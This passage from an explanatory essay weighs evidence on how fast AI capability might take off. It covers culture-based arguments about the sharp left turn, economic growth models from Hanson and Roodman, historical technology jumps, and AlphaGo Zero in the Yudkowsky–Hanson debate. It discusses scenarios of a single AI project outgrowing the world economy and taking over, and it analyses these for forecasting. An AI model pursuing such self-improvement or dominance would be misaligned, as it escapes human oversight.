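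The calculation assumes that one brain update is worth at least as much as one round of selection, although a round of selection changes the frequency of many genes at once. It also seems to prove too much, because it implies that culture should overtake genes as soon as one part in 1.26 billion of what a generation learns is passed on. Young chimpanzees learn nut-cracking from their elders, so their species probably passed that threshold long ago without advancing as quickly as humans did.

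*We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, by Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, criticizes the same weak point in Pope's argument. Kulveit wrote it because Pope's essay had won first prize in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, and he thought part of it was misleading about evolutionary history. Animals have many ways to pass things on without genes, such as teaching, hormones in the womb, useful microbes and changes to the environment like beaver dams. If these channels are useful and evolve often, it would be surprising if evolution had left a huge gain from them unused. Kulveit called Pope's story something between "speculative" and "wrong". An alternative is that culture began a new kind of evolution, in which ideas vary, compete and spread.

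One way to defend Pope's account is to distinguish passing knowledge on from accumulating it. Suppose each generation keeps 95 percent of its culture and adds a fixed amount. The stock then levels off at twenty times that amount, which gives the species a constant advantage but no further growth. Now suppose that knowledge also helps people find more knowledge, so each generation adds a percentage of the previous generation's stock. If it adds 4 percent, the stock shrinks by 1 percent a generation, and if it adds 6 percent, the stock grows by 1 percent. A slight improvement in memory, teaching or group size could therefore make a static culture keep growing, with no sudden change in individual intelligence. This version fits the chimpanzee case better than Pope's raw figures do, but it makes growth depend on crossing a threshold, and nobody has shown which of the possible improvements brought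 human ancestors across it.

### Whether AI has the same bottleneck

Pope argues that AI developers already avoid evolution's waste. They put most of their compute into training one large model, not into millions of small ones that they then delete. They train each new model from scratch, but with much more compute than the last. If each model uses ten times as much compute as its predecessor, all the earlier models together use only about 11 percent as much as the newest. Reusing all that earlier work perfectly would help only a little, so he sees no untapped gain like the billionfold difference between learning and selection.

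He also looked at AI methods that resemble evolution, in which an outer process adjusts an inner learner. One such method used 10 to 40 times as much compute on the inner learner as on the outer process, but later researchers removed nearly all of that inner work and got about the same performance. This is some evidence that developers have little reason to recreate the imbalance that preceded human culture.

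His argument applies better to training AI than to using it. If millions of copies of an AI solve problems every day and most of what they work out never reaches the next model, much of their learning is lost when the task ends, as an animal's is lost when it dies. A way to keep and combine that learning could bring a jump of the kind he describes, though the size of the jump would depend on how much of the learning is new. Another reader suggested that culture could boost AI even more than it boosted early humans, because an enormous stock of knowledge already exists for any system that can understand it deeply and build on it. The scientific revolution may have been a second human take-off of this sort.

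Pope accepts that a fast takeoff could happen if AIs contribute more to AI research than people do, or if they seek out new training data for themselves. He expects either route to be less abrupt than the human case, because neither would suddenly introduce an optimizer many orders of magnitude faster than the previous one.

Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, defended a version of the sharp left turn in a January 2025 review of the dispute. He emphasizes that people built language, science and technology without anyone handing them new training data. AIs that could make similar open-ended progress on their own would differ in kind from models that mostly absorb what people have already worked out. This weakens Pope's case, because starting with human culture as training data is different from being able to extend it.

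Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the wider argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Clara Collier, reviewing it in *Asterisk* magazine, objected that its argument depends on a sudden jump in AI capability but does little to defend the claim that one will happen. Max Harms, who works at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, replied that the danger they describe does not depend on a sudden jump.

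### Observations that would favor each explanation

If Christiano is right, progress should be smooth in whatever developers have worked hard to improve, and jumps should come mainly in abilities they had neglected. OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which Pope quotes, fits the first prediction, since the company predicted some aspects of the model's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. A large jump in AI's general usefulness, after years of heavy spending to improve it, would be strong evidence against his view.

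If Yudkowsky is right, a small change to an already well-developed system will sometimes improve many abilities at once, including ones its training data hardly covered. Researchers could test this by removing a subject from the training data and checking whether a slightly larger or better-designed model can work it out anyway. If models' abilities are always only as broad as their training data, that would support Pope, who attributes human generality to the growing range of things people learn from each other.

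The cultural explanation suggests a different experiment. Researchers could give two groups of AIs the same compute and the same long series of problems, let one group keep and share what it learns, and erase the other group's memory after each problem. If the sharing group's lead soon leveled off, that would mean sharing brings a fixed advantage, as it seems to for chimpanzees. If the lead kept widening with no new human data, the AIs would have the kind of accumulation that Byrnes describes, and how fast it widened would be better evidence about takeoff than anything in the comparison with chimpanzees.

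## Economic growth after farming and industry

If people owe most of their success to knowledge that they pass on and add to, the growth of that knowledge should show in how many people the world could feed and, later, in how much they produced. Economists have estimated both back to long before written records. Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* treats it as undisputed that output has grown far faster in the last 200 years or so than in any earlier period. People disagree about whether this speedup was the latest in a series of jumps, part of a single accelerating curve, or a one-time event.

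### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) describes the last two million years as a few long periods, which Hanson calls growth modes, in which the economy doubles at a roughly constant rate. He started with estimates of world output by the economic historian Brad De Long, who derived them from population figures by assuming that most people in the past lived near subsistence. For the oldest part, Hanson used newer population estimates instead. He also added the growth of the largest animal brains as a mode that came before the human economy.

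| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings while it dominated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | – | About 16 |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 150 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | About 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 140 times | More than 9.2 by 2000 |

Robin Hanson estimates that the new, industrial part of the world economy doubles every 6.3 years. The economy as a whole has never grown that fast, and doubles about every 15 years. His formula combines an old part x and a new part y as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). When a is 1, this is an ordinary sum. When a is large, the economy switches abruptly to the larger part, and when a is close to zero, the two parts mix slowly. The best-fitting value of a was 2.4 for the transition to farming, which makes it abrupt, and 0.094 for the transition to industry, which makes it so gradual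 that the new part overtakes the old only around 2020.

He assumed the next mode would be faster than industry by one of the ratios in the table. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these ratios gives a doubling time between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. He called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate", but the precision depends on his choice of formula. A plain sum of four exponentials fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7. It splits industry into two modes, in which output doubles every 58 and every 15 years. The speed-ups then range from about 4 to about 270, so the next doubling time could be anything from three weeks to four years. Given only the data up to 1900, the plain sum also predicted the twentieth century better. Output rose 37-fold, compared with predictions of 35-fold from the plain sum and 22-fold from his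 preferred formula.

He repeated the forecast for a wider audience in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, where he says that speed-ups of 60 to 250 times would make the economy double in a week to a month. But dividing today's doubling time of 15 years by those ratios gives three weeks to three months.

The starting date is even harder to predict. If industry dominates for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have begun in 1976 or 1996. If it lasts for 16 doublings, as brain growth did, the next mode would begin in 2072. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson says only that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century.

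### Growth across a whole economy

Hanson expects the next speed-up to involve the whole economy because improving one part of a large system usually does little for the whole. For example, a tractor has thousands of parts, and even a spectacular improvement to one of them usually makes the tractor only slightly better. The economy has more parts than any machine, and he thinks most small improvements come from people who build and use things, not from research laboratories. Mining, energy and transport are each too small a share of a rich economy for a breakthrough in one of them to change overall growth much.

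Labour is different because about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. Factories could make machine workers much faster than families and schools can raise and train human ones, and their cost would fall as quickly as the cost of computing. Hanson therefore argues in IEEE Spectrum that machines could produce extremely fast growth merely by matching people at most mental tasks, without having to redesign themselves. He mentions the idea of a single machine that makes a series of innovations in a week and takes over the world, but only as something a few people imagine.

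The single leading project Yudkowsky describes has to grow faster than everyone else, which is a stronger requirement than growing fast. Suppose the world economy doubles every month and one AI project produces a thousandth of its output. If the project also doubles every month, its share stays the same. If it doubles every two weeks, its output relative to everyone else's doubles each month, and it matches their combined output after about ten months. Economic history alone doesn't show why one project should keep such an advantage to itself.

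The farming transition shows that the gains from a new mode can be very uneven. A small number of people settled to farm, and their communities grew so quickly that they soon made up most of the world's population. This partly supports Yudkowsky's view, since many foragers never shared in the growth. But many communities farmed, and none got far ahead of the other farmers.

A new mode may also be visible before it affects total growth. Hanson notes that the number of scientific journals was already doubling about every 15 years from around 1750, when the economy still took about a century to double. Someone trying to spot the next mode could look for a small sector that already doubles every few weeks. But fast-growing sectors are common, and Hanson accepts that almost all of them slow once the size of the surrounding economy limits them.

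### One accelerating curve

The economist Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that population growth had been accelerating for most of human history, and that separate modes weren't needed to explain it. A larger population finds more ideas, and everyone benefits from all of them because many people can use the same idea at once. Until recently, better technology mostly let the land feed more people, who were about as poor as before. If technology grows at a rate proportional to population, and population keeps pace with technology, a world with twice as many people grows twice as fast.

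Kremer tested this partly on regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last Ice Age. By 1500, Eurasia and Africa together had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. Ranking them by size gives the same order. The comparison covers only a few regions, and they differed in many other ways.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a similar curve to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. Without its random shocks, the equation is:

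growth rate of Y = s·Y^B + δ

Y is world output, s reflects how much output people reinvest and how productive that is, and δ is a constant gain or loss, such as depreciation. B measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. When δ is zero, this is the earlier equation dy/dt = c·y^p with p = 1 + B, so growth accelerates if B is positive. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, so each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 1.46. The median year in which output becomes infinite on that curve is 2047, give or take 16 years.

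People had made this kind of prediction before. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues projected, apparently as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by about half.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) illustrates the feedback with a simple economy. It starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Each generation, people increase every input by the number of units produced. After one generation there are two units of each input. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. In the next generation each input rises from 2 to 6 and output reaches 36. A generation later, output reaches 1,764. If technology stays at one unit, output only doubles each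 generation. Standard growth models avoid the acceleration by assuming that technology improves at a constant rate however rich the economy becomes.

The equation fits worst in the period with the best data. When it was fitted only to the figures up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of its predictions. Output in 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile even when the fit included all the earlier data, while the figures since 1990 were unusually low. Random shocks would be unlikely to keep output on one side of the curve for so long. The pattern looks more like a distinct industrial speed-up followed by steadier growth, which fits Hanson's account better.

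A rough calculation shows that the economy has been growing much more slowly than the curve implies. If we leave out the shocks and δ, the time left until output becomes infinite is 1 divided by B times the growth rate. For the date to be 2047, the economy would have had to be growing by about 6.5 percent a year in 2019. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is only 3.7 percent a year, and starting from that rate moves the date to about 2069. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that the date also depends on which centuries are used to project an accelerating curve. Data from 0 to 500 CE give a date between 1700 and 2000, and data from 500 to 1000 CE give about 2100.

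### How good the early figures are

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, examined the evidence for this curve in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He agreed that growth sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution but found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. A one-off transition fits the data at least as well, partly because most of the premodern figures are extremely unreliable.

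Kremer's population estimates for the ten thousand years before the common era come largely from an atlas that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. McEvedy and Jones wrote that they hadn't just pulled numbers out of the sky, then added, "Well, not often." They also tended to infer a region's population from their view of its economy, so a growth curve fitted to their figures partly reflects what they already believed about growth.

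To check whether errors in the data would change his result, Roodman raised or lowered the earliest figures by a factor of about 2.7 and the later ones by progressively less. The median date moved only to 2043 or 2050. This test covers the possibility that the early figures are all too high or all too low, but not errors in the timing of ancient speed-ups and slowdowns, and that timing would distinguish one smooth curve from a series of modes. Much of Garfinkel's criticism concerns Kremer's version, where B is about 1, but growth would still accelerate with a B of 0.55 or even 0.1.

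Hanson's hunting mode has even less data behind it. He uses estimates of about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC, and there were perhaps four million when farming began. These imply doubling times of about 220,000 and 250,000 years, which fit steady growth, but three points that far apart would fit almost any pattern in between. In *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, he cites archaeological finds, such as a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later villages, as evidence that farming arrived about as gradually as his model requires. The single curve also predicts gradual change, so the finds don't help much in choosing between it and Hanson's model.

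These accounts differ on how output feeds back into innovation. On Roodman's curve, a larger economy has always innovated faster, and the steady growth of the last century is either a pause in that pattern or its end. In Hanson's model, growth feeds on itself at a fixed rate until a rare innovation changes that rate. If Garfinkel is right that the transition was a one-off, we can't use past growth to estimate the rate of the next speed-up. The industrial revolution is the only speed-up with reasonably good measurements, and one case is very little support for a forecast in weeks or a date in the 2040s.

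### Machines as extra workers

Growth in the richest countries has been roughly steady since the late nineteenth century, even though their economies have become much larger. Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman, offers an explanation in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*. If new ideas keep getting harder to find, steady growth requires ever more people looking for them. Growth could accelerate as long as more output led to more people, but once richer families began to have fewer children, extra output no longer brought extra researchers.

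AI could restore the link, because an economy can spend its output on computers that do the work of people. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* sets out Davidson's wider argument that if capital can replace labour, more capital produces more output, which pays for more capital. He defines explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year, or a doubling every 2.6 years.

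Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for and against explosive growth from AI in 2023. They found two further reasons to expect it: the number of digital workers could rise very quickly, and automating most jobs within a short period would raise output sharply even if it happened only once. The objections they considered included regulation, physical limits on production, and the possibility that tasks machines can't do would limit growth in the rest of the economy. They concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

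*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, mainly objects that a small change in one parameter can reverse these forecasts. In the simplest version, accumulated inputs follow the same equation with α in place of p, so growth eventually fades if α is slightly below 1 and goes to infinity if it is slightly above. This is correct, but it matters less over a few decades than it may seem. If the inputs start out growing 30 percent a year, then after they have grown a thousandfold, their growth rate would be about 21 percent with α at 0.95 and about 42 percent with α at 1.05. Both rates are far beyond anything in history.

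The objection would be much stronger if α were well below 1. With α at 0.7, growth would fall from 30 percent to under 4 percent over the same thousandfold increase. Land, energy or work that only people can do might push α down that far if they stay scarce. When Roodman added natural resources that economic activity uses up, his simulated economy took off and then collapsed.

### Cotton spinning

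Davidson's argument requires machines that can replace people in most kinds of work, whereas the industrial revolution shows what happened when machines replaced people in only one kind. Harold Catling, a historian of spinning, estimated the hours of labour needed to spin 100 pounds of cotton into fine yarn.

| Method | Approximate date | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Hand spinning in India | 18th century | 50,000 |
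| Crompton's mule | 1780 | 2,000 |
| Mule with 100 spindles | 1790 | 1,000 |
| Power-assisted mule | 1795 | 300 |
| Roberts's automatic mule | 1825 | 135 |

The labour needed to make a pound of yarn fell from 500 hours to less than an hour and a half, a 370-fold improvement within a lifetime. British output per head rose little by comparison. The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley estimated that it grew by about 0.2 percent a year from 1760 to 1800 and 0.5 percent a year from 1800 to 1830, which amounts to roughly a quarter over the seventy years. Earlier historians had estimated rates about three times as high.

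Most of the gap arises because spinning was a small part of the economy. Suppose spinning takes 4 of every 100 hours worked. If people want no more yarn than before, a 370-fold improvement frees almost 4 hours, so total output can rise by only about 4 percent. A machine that spun yarn with no labour would raise output hardly any more. If people buy so much more of the cheaper yarn that spinning keeps its 4 percent share of the economy, total output rises by about 27 percent. The example overstates spinning's share, since the whole British cotton industry, including weaving, made up less than 1 percent of national income in 1770 and only about 4 percent in 1801.

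Peter Temin disputed part of this picture in 1997. Britain also exported many other manufactured goods, he pointed out, which suggests that its industries were improving more widely than Crafts and Harley believed. But nobody has found growth in the whole economy close to the growth in spinning.

Yudkowsky can fairly cite this case to show that a few determined inventors can improve a narrow process hundreds of times over in a few decades. It is much weaker evidence for a feedback loop, because a better spinning machine helped people design the next one only by making money for its owner. If AI research is a narrow task like spinning, AI might improve it enormously with little early effect on the economy. But improved AI research, unlike improved spinning, would then produce better AI researchers.

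### Electric motors in factories

Electricity was useful in almost every industry, but it also took decades to raise productivity. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used this delay to explain why computers had so far done little to raise measured productivity. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they passed half only around 1920. Productivity growth in manufacturing then rose to about 5 percent a year in the 1920s, and David linked about half of that increase to the spread of electric motors.

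A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. At first, many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Workers could then stop one machine without stopping the rest, and managers could arrange machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft. New factories could be lighter, single-storey buildings.

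Owners had good reasons to wait. Their steam engines and buildings still worked, and electricity from power companies was expensive until the 1910s. Architects, engineers and managers also had to learn how to design a factory around small motors, and they could learn this only by building some. So the delay came from the cost of replacing everything around the motors and the time people took to learn, and had little to do with how good the motors were.

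### Whether AI has to wait

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, making useful products, and the diffusion of those products through the economy. They expect diffusion to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations, habits and laws change slowly. They note that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it was involved in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

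People who expect a fast takeoff reply that AI research can happen inside the company that makes the AI. In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, the leading company uses its best systems for its own research before selling them, so it doesn't have to wait for hospitals or banks to change how they work.

David's causes of delay seem weaker in such a company. It has no old machinery that must wear out before it switches, its staff already understand the new tool, and it can give a new model to every researcher on the day it is ready. I. J. Good's loop requires AI that can design AI well, but at first it doesn't require the rest of the economy to adopt anything. Slow diffusion is therefore good evidence that AI will affect total output gradually, but poor evidence about how fast AI itself will improve.

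Speeding up one part of a laboratory's work has a limited effect on the whole, as it did with cotton in the British economy. If AI does half the work of a research project instantly, the project takes half as long, and improving the AI at that half can't shorten it further. If AI does 90 percent of the work instantly, the project could go ten times as fast. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI can learn some abilities only through use in the world. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, had to put cars on real roads, and to do so slowly because of the risk of accidents.

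In a 2025 essay, Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect AI to raise growth enormously but doubt that research will be the main route to explosive growth. They argue that an AI able to do everything a researcher does would have skills broad enough to do much of the work in the rest of the economy. Machines would then start to replace other workers at about the time they replaced researchers, and the fastest growth would come from the whole economy at once, as Hanson expected. This depends on AI research being about as hard to automate as other jobs. It could be considerably easier, because a computer can run and score many AI experiments by itself.

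## How often single technologies have jumped ahead of trend

Growth in a whole economy averages over thousands of technologies, so one can leap ahead without much effect on the total, as cotton spinning did. A sudden jump in AI would be unremarkable, whatever caused it, if technologies often gain a century of progress in one step, but if they almost never do, anyone who predicts a jump needs a specific reason to expect one in AI. The best-known attempt to count past jumps is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which a small group of researchers expanded until 2020.

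### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts (2019) collected about ninety suggestions of inventions that might have caused a jump, many from replies to questions on Facebook and Quora. The researchers then looked for measures with usable records, such as how many pounds of cotton one person could clean of seeds in a day, and worked out how far ahead of trend each new record came.

In the researchers' example, a trend has been rising by two units a year and last stood at 600. Five years later an invention takes it to 800. At the old rate, those 200 units would have taken 100 years, which is 95 years more than the five it took, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. They also called a jump robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough to put the new point well outside any plausible continuation.

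How far ahead of trend a technology jumps depends as much on the earlier rate of progress as on the invention. On a trend of 20 units a year, the same 200 units would be ten years' worth of progress and would arrive only five years early, too little to count. A technology can therefore jump a century ahead much more easily in a field where progress has been very slow than in one where it is already fast.

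The size of a jump also depends on the assumed shape of the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. The researchers had no long record of all ships, so they compared it with British warships and found that it was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But warship growth was closer to a hyperbola, in which the percentage growth rate itself rises, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

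### Ten events in 38 trends

Of the 38 trends in the study, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 12 had a jump that was large and robust. Ten events produced all the large, robust jumps.

| Event | Measure | Years ahead | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Effort |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 | Effort |
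| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | New principle |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | New principle |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Neglected measure |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 | New principle |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | Over 100 | Effort and a new design theory |
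| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 | New principle and effort |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | About 500 | New principle |
| A copper-oxide superconductor, 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 140 | New principle |

The last column is a rough sorting, and several events could go in more than one group.

Grace (2020) announced these results in the blog post *Discontinuous progress in history*, which gives 37 trends in its opening but 38 in its summary, without explaining the difference. The post's percentages fit 38, since 20 trends are 53 percent of 38 but 54 percent of 37. The 37 is probably a slip or a leftover from an earlier count.

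The 12 trends with jumps are 32 percent of the 38 studied, but most of the 38 were included because someone already suspected a jump. AI Impacts therefore treats the figure as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. The figure also counts jumps at any point in the history examined, while forecasts of a sudden takeoff depend on a jump around the time AI reaches human level. The average trend had a 0.1 percent chance of a large robust jump in any year, or about 3 percent over thirty years. About one new record in 70 was such a jump. Jumps look uncommon by either measure, though Grace came away thinking they were more common than she had previously thought.

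### Nuclear weapons, telegraph cables and superconductors

Engineers rate an explosive by how many pounds of TNT would do the same work as one pound of it. Over about a thousand years this figure rose from 0.5 to 2, which is two doublings. In 1945 nuclear weapons raised it to about 4,500, another 11 doublings. At the old rate, that would have taken about 5,600 years on these round numbers, or about 7,000 by AI Impacts' fuller calculation. If we treated the old trend as linear instead, the same increase would have taken about three million years.

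Grace lists several features of nuclear weapons that may explain the jump. They released a kind of energy that no earlier explosive had used. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. Physicists recognised the possibility only when it was already worth a huge effort, so nobody had spent decades working toward it. A nuclear chain reaction also needs a minimum mass of material, which rules out a long series of very small bombs.

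The study found no clear gain in explosive power per dollar from nuclear weapons, though its evidence on cost is weak. But with a nuclear weapon, one aircraft could destroy a city. Similarly, an AI that was far more capable than earlier ones but cost as much to run for the same amount of work would show a jump in capability but not in cost-effectiveness. Which measure matters depends on whether people are worried about what the most powerful system can do or how widely it will spread.

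The choice of measure matters even more for the telegraph. Before 1858, a message from New York to London took over a week by ship. The first cable could carry 98 words in 16 hours, so for a 140-character message it was about 2,000 years ahead of the trend. But a ship was still faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words, and the cable failed after about a month. AI Impacts separately looked at how much information all kinds of telecommunication could carry, and how far, from 1840 to 2015. It found no jump of even ten years.

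Grace describes how steady progress in the speed and range of aircraft produced a jump in the record for Atlantic crossings, much as telegraphs had worked on land for years before one crossed the ocean. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the fastest ocean liners in 1909. If it could have flown the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But planes kept getting faster for another 16 years before they had the range to cross without stopping. The first nonstop flight, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner.

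This mechanism could easily apply to AI. A program might get steadily better at each step of a job but be useless on its own until it can do every step, and then quickly take over the whole job. Someone who measured only completed jobs would see a jump that they could have predicted by measuring the steps. Grace makes the same point about missiles, which had to reach a very high speed to cross an ocean. Anyone following the trend in rocket speeds could have predicted the 1957 jump.

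Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. From 1911, when physicists discovered the first one, the record temperature rose by about 0.41 kelvin a year. The accepted theory seemed to rule out anything above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 two researchers tried copper-oxygen ceramics instead of metal alloys and found one that worked at around 30 kelvin. The next year a related material passed 90 kelvin, a rise of 60 kelvin that would have taken about 146 years at the old rate. After this jump, the record rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, about 14 times as fast as before, because researchers had a new family of materials to search.

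That change of pace may be more relevant to AI than the jump itself. Grace counted 15 trends in which the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a sharp change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds, a sudden advance in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

### Effort and neglected measures

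By contrast, jumps that came mainly from effort were followed by long periods in which nobody went further. Within about a century of Djoser, Egyptians had built a pyramid 146.5 metres high, but then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. It took about forty years for anyone to build a larger ship than the *Great Eastern*, which lost money and never filled its holds. In both cases someone decided to build far bigger than before, and others had little reason to follow. A company that spent a hundred times as much as its rivals on training one AI could produce a similar jump, but that would not be evidence that the next step would be as easy.

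The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away in the First World War, fired shells about 25 miles high, compared with about one mile for the previous record holder in the study. The gun was inaccurate and wore out its barrels quickly, and its main purpose was to frighten Parisians. Artillery makers could perhaps have built it earlier, but they weren't trying to improve altitude.

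Across the whole study, jumps were most common in what AI Impacts calls product features, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends in features averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. The six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job averaged only 0.3 jumps, none of them large. This supports Christiano's expectation that progress is smooth in whatever people are trying hardest to improve. The support is modest, because features are easier to measure and have better records. Only three measures tried to capture a technology's overall value, and their data were so poor that the researchers could easily have missed a jump.

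### Image recognition and chess

The study included two measures of AI, and neither had a jump of ten years. One was the error rate in ImageNet, a contest in which programs label photographs. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won by such a wide margin that most researchers in the field soon switched to neural networks. The winning error rates were 28.2 percent in 2010, 25.8 percent in 2011 and 16.4 percent for AlexNet. The rate had fallen 2.4 points the year before, so AlexNet made about four years' progress in one, which put it about three years ahead of trend.

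Two earlier contests are too few to establish a trend, and measuring jumps in calendar years makes it harder for any young, fast-moving field to show one. One reader suggested measuring jumps against the general pace of technology instead, and expected AlexNet to count as one by that measure. The error rate also leaves out the important fact that the same kind of network soon proved useful for speech, translation and games.

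The ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that Grace called a 2008 point only four years ahead of the trend "eye-catching". The ratings reflect both better programs and faster computers, so they don't show how much each contributed.

### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

The board game Go, the most dramatic AI case of the period, was not among the 38 trends. According to Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, AI Impacts had listed it as a particularly important case to check, with an adjustment for hardware. Google's AI company DeepMind built a series of Go programs called AlphaGo. The table gives their Elo ratings and the chips they used while playing. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about 75 percent of games.

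| Program | Elo rating | Chips used to play | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone, an earlier program | About 1,900 | – | – |
| AlphaGo Fan, 2015 | 3,144 | 176 GPUs | Beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 |
| AlphaGo Lee, 2016 | 3,739 | 48 TPUs | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master, 2017 | About 4,800 | 4 TPUs | Beat Ke Jie, the world number one, 3–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | 5,185 | 4 TPUs | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 and Master 89–11 |

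GPUs are graphics chips, and TPUs are Google's chips for neural networks. For comparison, the World Economic Forum (2017) puts Ke Jie's rating at about 3,700.

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* calls AlphaGo a discontinuous improvement on earlier Go programs. The first AlphaGo was about 1,200 rating points ahead of Crazy Stone. If the two were a year apart and Go programs had been gaining less than about 110 points a year, AlphaGo would have been more than ten years ahead of trend. But it played on far more hardware than an ordinary program, so part of the gain came from spending more on the match, and AI Impacts wanted to adjust for that.

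AlphaGo Zero is harder to explain by hardware. Earlier versions of AlphaGo began by studying thousands of human games, but *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes a program that started with random moves and learned only by playing itself. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who would win. A search program used those suggestions to look ahead and choose better moves than the network could alone. Training then adjusted the network to predict the moves the search chose and the winner of each game. The improved network strengthened the search, which made the next round of games better.

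The Morning Paper's *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. Although this took only three days, the program played about 4.9 million games in that time, which would take a person playing five games a day nearly 2,700 years.

AlphaGo Zero's training was a real feedback loop, since each gain in skill produced better training games, but progress soon slowed. The three-day run started from random play and ended above 4,000 points. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days, about 13 times as long, and it reached 5,185, only about 1,000 points higher. The training method stayed the same throughout. In Yudkowsky's terms, all the improvement was at the object level, because AlphaGo Zero never designed a better way to learn Go.

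### Opposite lessons from the same program

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the 2008 argument with Hanson. People had built up knowledge of Go over centuries, and a simpler program did better without any of it. He thought Hanson had expected the need for such knowledge to slow AI down. Hanson had also expected AI to depend on many specialised parts from many companies, but one laboratory had built AlphaGo Zero mostly from ideas already public. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human. Yudkowsky concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM."

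Hanson replied that computers had been superhuman at narrow tasks for decades. Sorting a list and fitting a line to data are simple, general methods that no person can match, and neither brought human-level AI much closer. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more tool of this kind. Most useful software combines simple tools in complicated ways, and he expected an AI able to do most jobs to be built the same way. He had asked whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy, and he thought progress at a single game was weak evidence about that.

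Hanson was right that success at Go doesn't show how fast a general AI would improve. Go has fixed rules, a clear winner and a perfect simulator that takes very little computation to run. AlphaGo Zero could play 4.9 million games against itself in three days, but a drug company can't test drugs that quickly. Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo is not a general AI, but he pointed out that people had still taken centuries to learn the game. He argued that if even an AI as general as a human had to improve slowly, a less general program should not have improved this fast. His argument is a fair challenge to anyone who uses human learning speeds to predict how fast AI will improve.

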